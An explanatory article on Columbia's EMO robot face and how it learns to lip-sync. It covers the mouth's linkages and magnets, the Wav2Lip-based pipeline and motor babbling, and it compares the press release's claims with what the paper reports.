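# How Columbia's EMO robot learned to lip-sync

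## What did the Columbia team build, and why are lips hard for a robot?

EMO is a robotic head with a soft silicone face that moves its lips in time with speech and song. The Creative Machines Lab at Columbia University built it under the roboticist Hod Lipson, and Yuhang Hu led the work as a doctoral student. Small motors beneath the skin push and pull the face into expressions. Each eye contains a camera, the head has a microphone and speaker, and the base holds a computer. Lipson calls the lip-syncing robot EMO in The Debrief's news report *This is the Missing Link in Robotics*, but the robot has no name in the scientific paper. Alibaba's video model, also called EMO, is unrelated.

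Hu, Lin and colleagues published *Learning realistic lip motions for humanoid face robots* in Science Robotics on 14 January 2026. They claim that their robot can work out lip movements from the sound of speech without a library of mouth movements prepared by hand, that the result beats simpler methods, and that it carries over to ten languages absent from the robot's training. They call the performance "far from perfect", and write in the supplement that they wanted to find out whether the method improves on simple alternatives, more than to prove any given level of realism.

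Columbia Engineering's publicity piece, *A Robot Learns to Lip Sync* (2026), went further, presenting EMO as the first robot able to learn lip motions for speech and singing. It credits this partly to hours of YouTube videos, although the paper describes a less direct process. The claim to be first depends on the word "learn", because other robots had already synchronized their lips with speech, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, but by following rules that engineers wrote.

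### From Eva to EMO

In a 2026 interview with the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经), *对话首形科技U航*, Hu said the lab started work in 2019 on a face that could teach itself expressions. That work produced Eva, an earlier face robot, which the lab described in two papers in 2021. Cables moved Eva's skin, and a cable can pull but not push. Hu and colleagues say this limit and too few independent movements are why older robot faces have trouble matching their lips to speech.

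EMO followed in 2024, and its first published skill was smiling. According to *Robot, can you say ‘Cheese’?* (Evarts, 2024), the head had 26 actuators (motors or similar parts that produce movement) and could predict a person's smile about 840 milliseconds before it happened. The team first had the robot make random faces in front of a camera for a few hours to learn which motor commands produced which expressions. They then showed it videos of human faces, frame by frame. One AI model learned to spot the small changes that come before an expression, and another produced the motor commands to match. Predicting the smile mattered because a smile returned late looks insincere.

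The 2026 robot also has 26 facial motors, by Columbia Engineering's count, and it too begins by making random movements and watching the results. Speech is harder than smiling because a smile can last a second or two and still look right if its shape is slightly off, while a talking mouth has to form several different shapes every second.

### Sounds, mouth shapes and motors

A phoneme is a unit of speech sound that distinguishes one word from another. Changing the /b/ in "bat" to /k/, for example, makes the word "cat". English has roughly 37 to 41 phonemes, depending on the dialect and how they are counted. A viseme is a visible mouth shape, and several phonemes often share one. "Pat", "bat" and "mat" look the same when mouthed silently because each begins with a bilabial, a sound made by closing both lips. The differences between /p/, /b/ and /m/ arise out of sight, in the throat and nose.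 Hu and colleagues sort their robot's mouth shapes into 12 visemes.

So a robot needs far fewer mouth shapes than there are sounds, but some of those shapes must be exact. The lips have to close completely for a /b/ to look right, whereas an "ah" still looks right with the jaw a few millimetres too low.

Whether a robot can make the shapes depends first on its degrees of freedom, the independent directions in which a mechanism can move. EMO's mouth has ten, while a ventriloquist's dummy whose jaw only drops and rises has one, like a door on a hinge. However well it is controlled, such a dummy can't purse its lips for the "oo" in "blue".

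Adding motors also creates difficulties. Programs that animate faces on a screen already learn convincing lip movements from large collections of video, but a drawn mouth can jump to any position at once. A physical mouth can't, because motors take time to start and stop, parts can collide, and stretched silicone resists being pulled. A command that works well on a screen may therefore move a real face too late or not far enough.

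Viewers' reactions are another difficulty. The uncanny valley is the idea that people warm to a robot as it becomes more humanlike, but find it unpleasant when it seems almost human. Some people react this way to waxworks. Lipson told The Debrief that lip motion accounts for about half of the problem. That is an opinion, and the 2026 study did not test it. The team asked viewers which of several clips matched best, but not whether any of them felt creepy.

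### Why people notice a small error

Better evidence that lips matter comes from research on hearing. In 1976 the psychologists McGurk and MacDonald dubbed the sound "ba-ba" onto film of a person saying "ga-ga". According to the review *Visual Influences on Auditory Behavioral, Neural, and Perceptual Processes*, about 98% of adults reported hearing "da-da", which was in neither the sound nor the picture. The illusion persisted even when people knew about the trick.

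Later studies have found the effect less universal. Recent estimates range from 17% to 81% of adults, according to *A causal inference explanation for enhancement of multisensory integration by co-articulation*. In *A Laboratory Study of the McGurk Effect*, 324 twins watched nine such clips and reported the blended syllable 48% of the time on average, though the rate varied widely between people and between clips.

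Even at the lower rates, this matters for a talking robot, because a wrong mouth shape can look odd and also change what some listeners hear. If a robot leaves its lips apart on "ba", it shows something close to a "ga", and part of its audience might well hear "da". Hu and colleagues did not test for this, so it remains an inference from experiments with human faces.

Lip movements matter more when it is noisy. Behavioural studies have found that listeners who can see a talker's face can follow speech through around 10 to 15 decibels more noise. People appear to use this benefit without being told to. Hadley, Brimijoin and Whitmer (2019), in *Speech, movement, and gaze behaviours during dyadic conversation in noise*, recorded 30 people talking in pairs while the background noise varied between 54 and 78 decibels. As the noise grew louder, listeners looked more at their partner's mouth and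 less at the eyes. The participants' average age was 61 and many had some hearing loss, so they are a fair stand-in for the older people Hu and colleagues hope such robots will one day serve.

### Do lips take nearly half of our attention?

The 2026 paper opens with the statement that lip motion captures "nearly half of our visual attention during conversation". Columbia Engineering repeats this without the word "visual". Neither version mentions noise, but the only such figure in the body of the paper is for noisy environments, where gaze at the mouth reaches about 50 to 55%. That figure comes from an eye-tracking experiment published in 1998.

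In that experiment, ten people, half native English speakers and half native Japanese speakers, watched recorded monologues on a large screen while party noise played at four levels. At the loudest level, which made the speech hard to follow, they looked at the mouth about 55% of the time. With little or no noise, they looked at it about 35% of the time. Even that is an overestimate, because the researchers counted everything below the midpoint between the speaker's eyes and mouth as "mouth".

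Studies of real conversations have found similar or lower figures. Rogers, Speelman and colleagues (2018), in *Using dual eye tracking to uncover personal gaze patterns during social interaction*, put eye-tracking glasses on both partners in four-minute conversations between people getting acquainted. When listeners looked at their partner's face, they spent 34% of that time on the mouth and 43% on the eyes. Speakers spent 29% on the mouth. Including the time people spent looking away from the face, they looked at the mouth for roughly a quarter of the conversation. Vehlen, Spenthof and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of an eye tracking setup for studying visual attention*, used a concealed tracker and treated the nose as a separate region. Their participants spent about 10 to 15% of their listening time looking at the mouth and 46% looking at the eyes.

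The estimates vary partly because the studies used different methods. In experiments with single spoken sentences, people looked mostly at the mouth while the sentence lasted. People also differ from one another. Rogers and colleagues found that some looked mostly at the eyes and others mostly at the mouth, and that each person did the same with different partners. For ordinary talk in a quiet room, though, between a tenth and a third seems a better summary than "nearly half".

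The overstatement weakens the case for better lips less than it might seem. Gaze is only a rough guide to what people take in. The McGurk illusion is about as strong when viewers look at another part of the face as when they look at the lips, which suggests that peripheral vision picks up enough of the lips to influence hearing. A listener looking EMO in the eye may still register a mouth that fails to close.

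### Two older ways to move a robot's mouth

The simplest method opens the robot's jaw wider as the sound gets louder. Hu and colleagues describe this as the traditional approach in many face robots. It needs one motor and doesn't use the words, so it works immediately with any voice in any language, and the mouth at least stops moving when the speech stops.

Its weakness is that loudness is a poor guide to lip shape. "Ah" and "oo" can be equally loud, but "ah" needs an open mouth and "oo" a small round one. A hummed /m/ can be quite loud with the lips firmly shut, and a loudness-driven jaw will open for it. The method therefore gets bilabials wrong, and those are the sounds where a mistake is easiest to see.

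The other traditional method starts from the phonemes. Engineers design a mouth movement for each sound or group of sounds, including its path and duration, and software plays the movements in order as the robot speaks. Hu and colleagues cite a system by Strathearn and Ma (2021) that drives a precisely engineered mechanical mouth this way. Ishi and colleagues (2012) took a related approach for remotely operated robots, choosing predefined movements based on the acoustic features of the operator's voice rather than phonemes. Hu and colleagues accept that such work shows rules can achieve accurate synchronization. The rules are also easy to inspect. If the robot fails to close its lips on a /p/, an engineer can find the entry for /p/ and correct it.

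This approach is laborious because somebody has to design and tune every movement, then adjust its speed to the speech, which usually means that the system must first know the text. Lip shapes also depend on neighbouring sounds. Most people round their lips for the /s/ in "soup" before they reach the vowel, but not for the /s/ in "see", so a single stored shape for /s/ will look wrong in one word or the other. Engineers can write more rules to handle this, and still more for another language or a faster talker. Hu and colleagues' main objection is that the approach does not improve with more data, whereas a learned system might.

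### Intended uses, risks and a company

Hu and colleagues see uses for talking robots in education, cognitive stimulation and elder care, where they hope the robots could help slow cognitive decline. In the press release, Lipson and Hu also mention entertainment and medicine. The study measures lip movement and tests none of these uses.

The authors also warn that a robot that connects with people emotionally could exploit that ability to win the trust of unsuspecting users, especially children and older people. Even a well-meant product might encourage attachments that crowd out normal relationships. They say designers must guard against emotional manipulation and "overtrust" (relying on a machine more than its abilities justify), but they do not propose specific safeguards. The warning is awkward to act on because the people they consider most at risk are largely the ones they hope to serve.

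Making a robot more expressive does not always make people trust it more. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, had 50 people talk and make decisions with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. Pepper gestured, nodded and made eye contact with some participants, and stayed still with others. Both groups trusted the robot less when it interrupted or pushed illogical suggestions, but its mistakes aroused more suspicion when it was expressive. The experiment did not involve lip movement, so it bears on EMO only indirectly, but it suggests that a lifelike manner can make a robot's mistakes more damaging.

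Some of these questions are already commercial. The paper gives Hu's present address as AheadForm, which Hu founded in 2024, according to the Chinese broadcaster CGTN (2025). The company's Elf V1 robots have 30 motor-driven facial "muscles", and it intends its machines to serve as companions one day. In *一款靠脸吃饭的机器人，让雷军连投两轮*, 周 (2026) traces the firm's technology back to EMO and reports that the most likely buyers for now are game studios, museums, tourist sites and brands. AheadForm mostly makes heads and upper bodies. One is a replica of a video game character with skin warmed to 36.5 °C, and another product line tries to copy the face and voice of a real person. The company has raised money seven times but has disclosed little about its prices, orders or deliveries.

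In the paper, the authors declare no competing interests, though the lead author runs a business selling robot faces.

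## How does the face form the shapes of speech?

EMO's voice comes from a loudspeaker, so its mouth only has to look right. Ten degrees of freedom do that work, which Hu and colleagues divide as follows:

| Part of the mouth | Degrees of freedom | Main movements |
|---|---|---|
| Lip corners | 4 (two on each side) | Draw back and push forward |
| Upper lip | 3 | Rises and descends, turning outward on the way down |
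| Lower lip | 2 | Rises and descends, pivoting outward on the way up |
| Jaw | 1 | Opens and closes |

Two stacked motors drive each lip corner. A single motor could only move the corner back and forth along one path, but two can place it anywhere within a small area. The corner can therefore draw back for the "ee" in "see" and push forward for the "oo" in "blue". Hu and colleagues do not explain how the upper lip's three movements differ.

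Columbia Engineering counts 26 motors in the whole face, which leaves about 16 for everything outside the mouth. The 2026 paper does not itemize them, but the design of the lab's earlier robot, Eva, suggests where they go. *Facially expressive humanoid robotic face* (Faraj, Selamet and colleagues, 2020) reports that Eva had 25 motors. Twelve pulled on the skin, two opened the jaw, five moved the eyes and eyelids, and six moved the neck.

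The subtraction is approximate because motors and degrees of freedom do not always match one to one. Eva's two jaw motors, for example, turned the same hinge, so together they provided one degree of freedom.

Ten is a lot for a robot's mouth, but the head in *Realistic Lip Motion Generation Based on 3D Dynamic Viseme and Coarticulation Modeling* (2026) has 14 in the mouth region, out of 29 altogether.

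### Pushing as well as pulling

Steel wires pulled Eva's silicone skin. Each wire ran from a motor inside the skull, through a narrow tube, to the back of the mask, like a bicycle's brake cable. When the motor turned, the wire pulled the skin by up to 15 millimetres. A thin wire bends when pushed, so the skin had to spring back by itself once the motor released the wire.

Wires that can only pull are a serious handicap for speech. To say "oo", a person pushes the lips forward, away from the skull. A wire could pull them that way only if it ran out in front of the face. Wires also can't push the silicone back after pulling it, so it returns at its own speed, even if the next sound has already started.

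EMO instead uses linkages, which are sets of rigid bars joined by pivots, like the arms that drive a car's windscreen wipers. Because the bars do not bend, a motor can push the lip out, pull it back, and control its speed in both directions.

Unlike Eva's cables, those connecting the motors to the skin of the robot face in *Facing the FACS* are arranged to push as well as pull. However, the face has only six such attachment points, and its jaw does not move.

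Linkages also take up scarce space in the head. Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE*, fitted 34 actuators into a 19.5-centimetre head by running cables to the brows, eyelids, cheeks and lips, but they still used rigid parts for the jaw and mouth corners. *Morpheus* (2025) describes another face that mixes cables and rigid parts, aiming for both precise control and compactness. EMO's designers chose rigid linkages for the lips, where pushing matters most.

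### Lips that turn outward

When people purse their lips, the lips push forward and roll outward, exposing more of their soft inner surface. A robot lip that slid straight down would cover the teeth but stay flat, and the mouth would look pressed shut.

In EMO, the part that holds the upper lip turns outward as it descends, so one movement both lowers the lip and turns it out. The lower lip has a pivot with no motor of its own, which swings outward as the lip rises and adjusts to the soft silicone resting on it. Engineers call such a joint underactuated because it has more ways to move than motors to move it. This lets the lip settle into a natural position without a motor forcing it to an exact angle.

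Hu and colleagues say the upper lip's movement imitates the pout in /w/, /r/ and /u/, the sounds that begin "we" and "red" and end "blue". In *A Novel Speech to Mouth Articulation System for Realistic Humanoid Robots*, Strathearn and Ma also stress rounded sounds. They argue that a robot that cannot move the corners of its mouth cannot form accurate lip shapes, no matter how well its jaw follows the speech.

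### Why magnets hold the skin on

Magnetic connectors join EMO's silicone skin to the linkages. The team superglued one half of each connector to the inside of the skin, and the other half sits on one of four mechanical holders around the mouth. The skin snaps into place and can be removed by hand. The magnets only hold the skin in position, while the motors and linkages behind them move it, although Nautilus' *The Quest for the Perfect Lip-Synching Robot* credits the connectors with the ten degrees of freedom.

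The quick release matters because soft skin is hard to design for. With a rigid robot arm, an engineer can calculate where the hand will be from the angles of the joints. Silicone stretches, bulges and folds between its attachment points, so a mechanism that moves as planned may still produce the wrong mouth shape. Hu and colleagues had to keep correcting positions and trying again. With magnets, they could take off the skin, change the mechanism and put the skin back. On a cable-driven face, they say, each round of changes also requires resetting every cable's zero point, the position from which the motor measures its pull.

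Magnets at the lips might seem risky, since the lips move more than most of the face. *Articulated Humanoid Head for a Robot Receptionist Capable of Natural Human Interaction* (2026) describes a head that uses magnets only where the skin stays still, and snap fasteners where motors deform it, to keep the attachment stable. Strathearn and Ma, however, attached their robot's skin to its mouth with small, powerful magnets. Hu and colleagues do not report how much force EMO's connectors can take or whether they ever came loose during speech.

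The same connectors make it easy to replace a worn skin or fit a different one. But a new skin would probably stretch a little differently, so the robot might have to relearn how its motors change its face.

### Forty sounds, twelve shapes

Hu and colleagues designed the mouth to cover 24 consonants and 16 vowels, roughly the full set of English sounds. It uses 12 visemes, or mouth shapes, so each serves a little over three sounds on average. The robot bites its lower lip for both /f/ and /v/, and pouts for both /w/ and /r/. For the groupings, they cite an online guide to the Preston Blair phoneme series, a set of mouth drawings for cartoon animators.

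Some of the groups are rough. The paper puts /h/ with /l/ and /n/, as sounds that expose the upper teeth. But people make /h/ in the throat, and their lips usually take the shape of the next vowel. The mouth is already round at the start of "who" and spread at the start of "he".

This is less of a problem for EMO than for a robot that follows rules, because EMO does not look up a viseme for each sound. The 12 shapes are a target for the hardware, and the robot learns separately which motor commands to use.

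The paper does not list motor positions for individual sounds, but the layout of the mouth shows roughly what three of them require.

For the /m/ in "mat", the lips have to meet along their whole width. The jaw rises, the lower lip moves up and the upper lip comes down until they touch, while the corners hold the ends of the mouth together. The soft silicone can flatten slightly to fill a small gap. Because the lips move separately from the jaw, EMO should be able to close its mouth without bringing its teeth together, as people do in the middle of "mama".

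The /f/ in "far" needs the lower lip to touch the upper teeth. The jaw closes most of the way and the lower lip rises, but the upper lip has to stay raised so that the teeth show. A mouth with only a moving jaw can't do this, because closing the jaw brings the lips together in a shape closer to an /m/. The /f/ shape is also awkward for EMO because its lower lip tends to pivot outward as it rises, when it needs to lie close against the teeth. Drawing back the corners of the mouth would pull the lip tighter and might solve the problem, though Hu and colleagues do not describe how the robot manages it.

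For the /u/ in "blue", both corners of the mouth push forward, which also brings them closer together and narrows the mouth. The upper lip comes down, the lower lip rises, and both turn outward. The jaw stays slightly open. The viewer sees a small round opening with the lips protruding around it. "Blue" is demanding because the lips start closed for /b/ and must then reach this shape and hold it.

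The paper's evidence that the mouth can form its shapes consists of photographs and videos. The paper does not report how far or how fast each part moves, or how wide a gap remains when the lips close. Photographs also can't show whether the mouth reaches a shape in time. In the press release, Lipson says the robot had particular difficulty with "B" and "W" sounds, although the designers intended the lips to both close and pucker.

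### What a drawn face does not have to deal with

EMO's motors must start and stop quickly to keep up with fast syllables. In "mama" the lips must close, open, close and open within a fraction of a second. If a movement starts late or runs slowly, the lips may still be closing when the vowel begins.

The pull of the skin is harder to allow for. The skin is one continuous sheet, so moving one part tugs on the others. The upper lip, for example, may need a stronger push when the corners of the mouth are drawn back than when they are relaxed. Doubling a motor's movement will not necessarily double the lip's movement, because the skin's resistance does not grow in a simple way. Hu and colleagues say these effects make some motions difficult and others impossible. These effects also make it hard to write a formula linking motor positions to mouth shapes, which is one reason the robot learns the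 link from pictures of its own face.

Collisions are a risk because the mechanism has to work in the narrow space between the teeth and the skin. Strathearn and Ma warn that any part that moves outside that space will show as a bump on the surface and may eventually wear through the silicone. They tested safe positions for their robot's mouth before connecting it to speech, because a motor that goes too far can damage both the skin and the machinery. The 3D-printed plastic parts that moved the mouth corners cracked under load, so Strathearn and Ma cut new ones from aluminium.

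More motors make collisions harder to avoid. *Automated Synthesis of Facial Mechanisms for Conversational Animatronic Robots* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents software that designs linkages for a given face and checks whether they would hit the skull or each other. When the software finds a collision, it first tries moving the mechanism. If the mechanism would have to move too far, the software reduces how far the part can travel. A crowded face may therefore lose some of its range of movement. This is a reason for caution about Hu and colleagues' suggestion that more degrees of freedom would improve EMO, although they add that these must come "in the appropriate ways".

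### A mouth without a moving tongue

The rest of EMO's equipment is more for conversation than for lip movement. The cameras in its eyes let it follow people with its gaze but can't film its mouth, so the team used a separate camera to record its lips. The computer is in the base, close to the motors it controls, to keep delays short.

Hu and colleagues do not mention a tongue, and none of the ten degrees of freedom moves one. The loudspeaker can still produce all the sounds of speech, but the robot can't show the tongue movements that go with them. English speakers use the tongue for /t/, /d/, /n/, /l/, /s/, /k/ and /g/, among others. Viewers probably miss little in most of these, since the tongue stays largely behind the teeth. The clearest loss is the "th" in "think", where the tip of the tongue often appears between the teeth. For an /l/, a person's tongue rises behind the upper teeth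 and can be visible in an open mouth, while EMO can only lift its lip to show the teeth.

Strathearn and Ma gave their robot a silicone tongue with a wire through the middle. They argue that designers often overlook the tongue because a robot doesn't need one to speak, and that its absence makes the mouth look less natural. Their tongue moves between low, middle and high positions but not forward and back, so it could rise for an /l/ but not come out between the teeth for a "th".

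The difference between lips and tongue also matters in one of Hu and colleagues' tests, in which EMO said "mat", "hat", "at" and "cat" as examples of words ending in a plosive, a consonant made by blocking the air and then releasing it. They write that plosives require the lips to close briefly. That is true of /p/ and /b/, but people make a /t/ by pressing the tongue against the ridge behind the upper teeth, with the lips apart. A robot that closed its lips at the end of "cat" would appear to be saying "cap".

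The mistake probably did not affect how EMO moved, because the robot follows a computer-made video of its own face speaking the words, not a written description of each sound. But the final /t/ in these words cannot show whether the lips close and open quickly enough. Words such as "papa" and "map", which the team also tested, are better for checking that.

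## What did the robot learn from videos of people?

Columbia Engineering describes two stages in EMO's training. The robot first made thousands of random faces in front of a mirror to learn how its motors move its face. The researchers then placed it in front of hours of YouTube videos of people talking and singing, so that its AI could learn how mouths move with different sounds.

The scientific paper describes the first stage, with a camera in place of the mirror, but not the second. Neither the paper nor its supplement mentions YouTube or describes any training on footage of people. Hu and colleagues trained their networks on 20,000 images of the robot's real face and 5,173 computer-made images of it. The information about how people move their lips came from an existing program, Wav2Lip, which another team had trained on videos of people talking.

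| | Press release | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| How the robot learned to use its motors | Random faces in front of a mirror | Random movements in front of a camera |
| Where the match between sounds and mouth shapes came from | Hours of YouTube videos of people | Wav2Lip |
| What the robot's own networks turn into movement | Sound | Images of the robot's face |

### From a sentence to a target video

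In the paper, EMO speaks a sentence in five steps:

1. The team enters some text, or a chatbot such as ChatGPT writes it.
2. A text-to-speech program turns the text into a recording of a synthetic voice.
3. Wav2Lip takes this recording and footage of EMO's own face, which the team filmed while the robot was making random movements. It redraws the mouth in each frame to fit the sound.
4. The result is the target video. It shows EMO's face speaking the sentence, although the real face has not yet done so.
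5. Two networks that the team trained itself turn the target video into motor commands, and the real face copies the video while the loudspeaker plays the recording.

The written words are used only in the first two steps. An existing recording can go straight to Wav2Lip, so the robot can also lip-sync to a song.

Only Wav2Lip connects sounds with mouth shapes. The team's own networks take in pictures and motor positions, not sound, so the robot itself learned to copy lip movements from video without hearing the speech. The paper's abstract describes the robot as inferring lip movements "directly from speech audio", which is fair for the whole chain, since sound goes in and movement comes out.

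Because the target video shows EMO's own face, the software can compare its mouth shapes directly with the robot's. A person's mouth has different proportions, so somebody would have to decide which shapes of EMO's silicone mouth matched the person's.

Wav2Lip has no information about the robot's motors or skin, so it can draw movements that the real face can't make. Hu and colleagues also treat the target video as the ideal, so if Wav2Lip draws the wrong lip shape, a robot that copies it accurately will make the wrong shape too.

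The team made some of the study's videos with Wav2Lip but used another lip-sync program, Heygem, for the reference clips in their viewer survey. They did not explain the change.

### How Wav2Lip learned to draw mouths

Prajwal, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2020), in *A Lip Sync Expert Is All You Need*, introduced Wav2Lip, a tool for matching a speaker's lips to a new soundtrack, as in dubbed films and translated lectures. They wanted it to work with any face and voice, without first being trained on the person in the video.

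Wav2Lip draws the mouth with a network called the generator. In training, the generator receives a frame of a real video with the lower half of the face covered, another frame of the same person, and the matching sound. It then predicts the covered half.

A generator trained by penalizing each pixel that differs from the original image can score well while drawing the lips badly, because they make up less than 4% of the image. Prajwal and colleagues found that a generator trained this way began to reshape the lips only about halfway through training.

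They therefore added a second network to score the lip-sync. It takes five consecutive frames of the lower face (a fifth of a second at 25 frames per second) and a snippet of sound, and estimates the probability that they match. It learned to do this from real videos, with the sound and picture taken from the same moment in some examples and from different moments in others.

The judge converts the frames into one list of numbers, *v*, and the sound into another, *s*. It then measures how nearly the two lists point in the same direction:

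P = (v · s) / (‖v‖ ‖s‖)

A value of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means none. The generator's penalty is −log P, which is small when P is near 1 and rises steeply as P approaches 0. The penalty is about 0.1 when the judge's probability is 0.9, and 2.3 when it is 0.1. The total penalty combines this with the pixel comparison and a third term, from another network, that penalizes blurry or unnatural faces.

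Prajwal and colleagues' main insight was to finish training the judge before starting to train the generator. Many image-making systems train the two together, but the generator's early pictures are full of flaws, and a judge that keeps training on them learns to detect smudges instead of bad timing. When the team allowed this, the judge's accuracy at spotting mismatched sound fell from 91.6% to 73.6%. The judge in LipGAN, an earlier program, was about 56% accurate, little better than chance.

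Both the judge and the generator learned from the training portion of LRS2, about 29 hours of clips of people speaking on BBC television. The Wav2Lip study used YouTube only as a source of test clips. So a program in EMO's chain did learn from hours of videos of people talking, but researchers in Hyderabad and Bath trained it in 2020, and Hu and colleagues do not report training it any further.

It is unclear how well Wav2Lip suits this job. Prajwal and colleagues asked 14 people to rate the synchronization of its videos out of 5. The average was 4.24 when the new soundtrack came from another real recording, and 3.98 when it was synthetic speech, which is what EMO normally uses. Unaltered videos scored 4.83. Its developers say the program also works on computer-generated faces, but a silicone robot looks very different from the people in its training footage. That footage is also in English,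 which matters when the robot speaks other languages. The Columbia team does not report a separate check of how well the mouths in its target videos matched the sound.

### What newer programs do

Wav2Lip, now six years old, changes only the lower part of the face and draws each frame separately, leaving the head and eyes as they were in the original video. Many newer programs, such as SadTalker (2023), EchoMimic (2024) and FLOAT (2025), produce a whole moving face from one still picture and an audio recording. SadTalker and FLOAT first work out the motion in a compact numerical form and then draw the frames from it.

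This has made the videos more natural, but it may not have improved the lip-sync much. Fu and colleagues ran several of these programs on the same 86 clips of people talking. On a standard measure of how much a set of generated videos differs from real ones, SadTalker scored 193 and FLOAT scored 70 (lower is better). Their lip-sync errors were almost the same, at 10.5 and 10.4. On a second set of clips, FLOAT's lip-sync error was slightly higher than SadTalker's.

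That comparison did not include Wav2Lip, and its lip-sync measure is imperfect. In tests by Prajwal and colleagues, who introduced the measure, Wav2Lip's videos scored slightly better than real ones. Still, the comparison suggests that putting a newer program into EMO's chain might improve the rest of the face more than the mouth.

Fu and colleagues argue that making a video of a face and then working out the motor commands from it adds delay and lets flaws in the image affect the movement. Their system, ROSE, turns sound into a compact description of facial motion and turns that into motor commands, without making a video.

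ROSE also learned from videos of people, as EMO did according to the press release. Its developers trained the network that represents facial motion on 32,021 clips of people, digital characters and robots. The human footage came from three public collections. They then used videos of people talking, with sound, to teach a second network which movements go with which sounds.

### Is there other support for the YouTube account?

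The best support is an email from Lipson to The Debrief, in which he says the robot's AI learns to control its face "by watching humans" and then comparing them with its own reflection. Lipson is one of the paper's senior authors, so his first-hand account deserves some weight. But he does not mention YouTube or identify which network learned from people, and he reverses the order of the two stages in the press release. The web page for the robot's album, Creative Machines Lab's *hello world_*, similarly says the robot learns "directly by observing humans", without giving details.

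News coverage adds little to the press release and the paper. New Atlas' *Lip-syncing robot watches your face to speak like you* names Columbia University as its source and changes the press release's "hours" of YouTube videos to "many hours". CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, also repeats the YouTube account and quotes the press release. Neither report is independent evidence for that account. Nautilus instead reports, in line with the paper, that the team trained its models on recordings of the robot and added AI-generated videos of "ideal" lip movements.

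The study's public data also fit the paper. Hu and colleagues list three sets of files: images of the real robot with the motor commands that produced them, computer-made videos of the robot speaking, and the computer-made videos for the evaluation. None of these sets is footage of people. The paper states that all the data supporting the study are in this collection, so if copyright had kept the team from sharing YouTube clips, the description would probably mention them. Readers can also check the code and trained model, which the team has published.

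An earlier study may explain the confusion. In 2024, the lab used videos of people to teach EMO to predict people's expressions. eeNews Europe reports that there were nearly 800 videos, and Tomorrow's World Today reports that they came from YouTube, though the latter article incorrectly gives the robot 24 motors instead of 26.

Even so, that training could not have taught the robot to lip-sync, because the predicting network received no sound and so could not learn which mouth shapes go with which sounds. The network received the positions of 113 points on a person's face over nine video frames, according to the lab's description of the 2024 data, *Data and trained models for: Human-robot facial co-expression* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

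The writer of the press release may have blended the two studies, or used "watching YouTube videos" loosely to describe Wav2Lip's training. The lab may also have done further work with human videos that it left out of the paper. These are guesses, and none of them assumes that anyone meant to mislead. The paper shows that the system it describes can work without the robot ever seeing a video of a person, but it can't rule out that someone in the lab showed it one.

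The paper describes no way for the robot to improve by interacting with people, although Lipson says in the press release that "the more it interacts with humans, the better it will get". Meeting people would not change any of the networks, and neither would playing more YouTube videos in front of the robot's cameras. More footage of people could help if somebody used it to improve or replace Wav2Lip, and more footage of the robot could improve its control of its own face. Hu and colleagues present learning from interactions as a future possibility. As a next step, they propose a module that learns from matched sound, video and motor data.

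### Is EMO's software a VLA?

The press release calls the mirror stage a "vision-to-action" language model, or VLA. In robotics, VLA normally stands for "vision-language-action". A VLA takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary words, such as "put the cup in the sink", and produces the movements to carry it out. Google DeepMind popularized the term in 2023 with its RT-2 model. Developers usually build a VLA on a large model already trained on text and pictures, so the robot can respond sensibly to objects and requests that were not in its own training.

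EMO's networks do nothing like this. They receive no instructions or words. The text of a sentence goes only to the text-to-speech program, and the motor network receives the sentence as a series of pictures of a mouth. That network is a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, but it processes compressed facial images and motor positions instead of words.

The paper uses the term "self-model", not VLA, for a model of how the robot's own body responds to commands. This term describes the mirror stage much better. New Atlas repeated the press release's label, while The Debrief changed it to "vision-to-action learning model", which is more accurate because it leaves out language.

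### Self-supervision and imitation

The paper reasonably calls EMO's training "self-supervised", meaning that the correct answers come with the data, so people do not have to label examples by hand. When EMO makes a random face, the computer records both a picture of the face and the command that produced it.

Wav2Lip's judge learned in a similar way. A video of someone talking contains matching sound and lip movements, and pairing the picture with sound from another moment creates a mismatch. People had to supply the speech, but they did not have to label which mouth shape went with which sound.

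"Imitation" is fair in a narrower sense. Hu and colleagues write that the computer-made videos provided movements "for the robot to imitate", and the real face does copy them. But in robotics, learning by imitation usually means learning from a person's demonstration of the task, and no person demonstrated anything to EMO. It learned human lip movements only indirectly, through the computer-made videos, and it copies the mistakes in those videos too.

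## How does the robot turn a picture of a mouth into motor commands?

The target video shows EMO's face speaking a sentence, but not how to move the motors. To work that out, Hu and colleagues had the robot make random movements, recorded what each one did to its face, and trained two neural networks on the recordings instead of writing rules. The first network condenses a picture of the face into 16 numbers, and the second turns those numbers into motor commands.

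### Learning from random movements

Roboticists call these random movements motor babbling, after the sounds babies make before they can talk. They make up Columbia Engineering's "mirror" stage and produce a set of pairs:

D = {(Xₜ, Aₜ) | t = 1, …, N}

Here Xₜ is the picture at moment t, Aₜ is the command the motors were following, and N is the number of frames.

When the robot babbles, it sends a command to its motors and sees which face results. To speak, it must do the reverse and find a command that produces a given face. Roboticists call a model that does this an inverse model. The reverse problem is harder, partly because several commands can produce similar faces. A slightly lower jaw with a raised lip, for example, might look much like a higher jaw with a lowered lip.

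The robot also can't try every combination of mouth movements. If each of the mouth's ten independent movements had only five positions, there would be 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. The training set has 20,000 real frames, about 0.2% of that number. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Smile Like You Mean It*, had the same problem with Eva, the lab's earlier robot. They gave ten of its motors five positions each and recorded 16,000 random steps. In both cases, the networks have to interpolate between faces the robot has tried.

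Moving both sides of the face together would shrink the problem. The lab did this in its 2024 smiling study, partly to keep the model small, according to *Data and trained models for: Human-robot facial co-expression*. Pairing EMO's lip corners would leave eight independent movements and about 390,000 combinations. The 2026 paper does not mention whether the team did so.

If the camera ran at 30 frames a second, 20,000 frames would be only 11 minutes of video. Fu and colleagues used the same technique for ROSE and recorded 129,431 frames.

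The paper describes the babbling as random movements in one passage, but in another it lists opening, closing, pushing out and drawing back the lips, along with combinations that resemble the shapes of speech. The second description may refer to later rounds of training, when the robot practised movements closer to speech. The paper also describes the camera inconsistently, as front-facing in the text and as having a side view in a figure caption. The angle matters because a view from straight ahead hides how far the lips stick out, which is much of what makes an "oo" look right.

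### Sixteen numbers for each picture

To use these recordings, the software has to judge which real picture most resembles a given target picture. Comparing pictures pixel by pixel would work badly. A colour picture of 480 by 320 pixels, the size the lab used for Eva, contains 460,800 numbers, and a change in lighting could alter more of them than a movement of the lips would.

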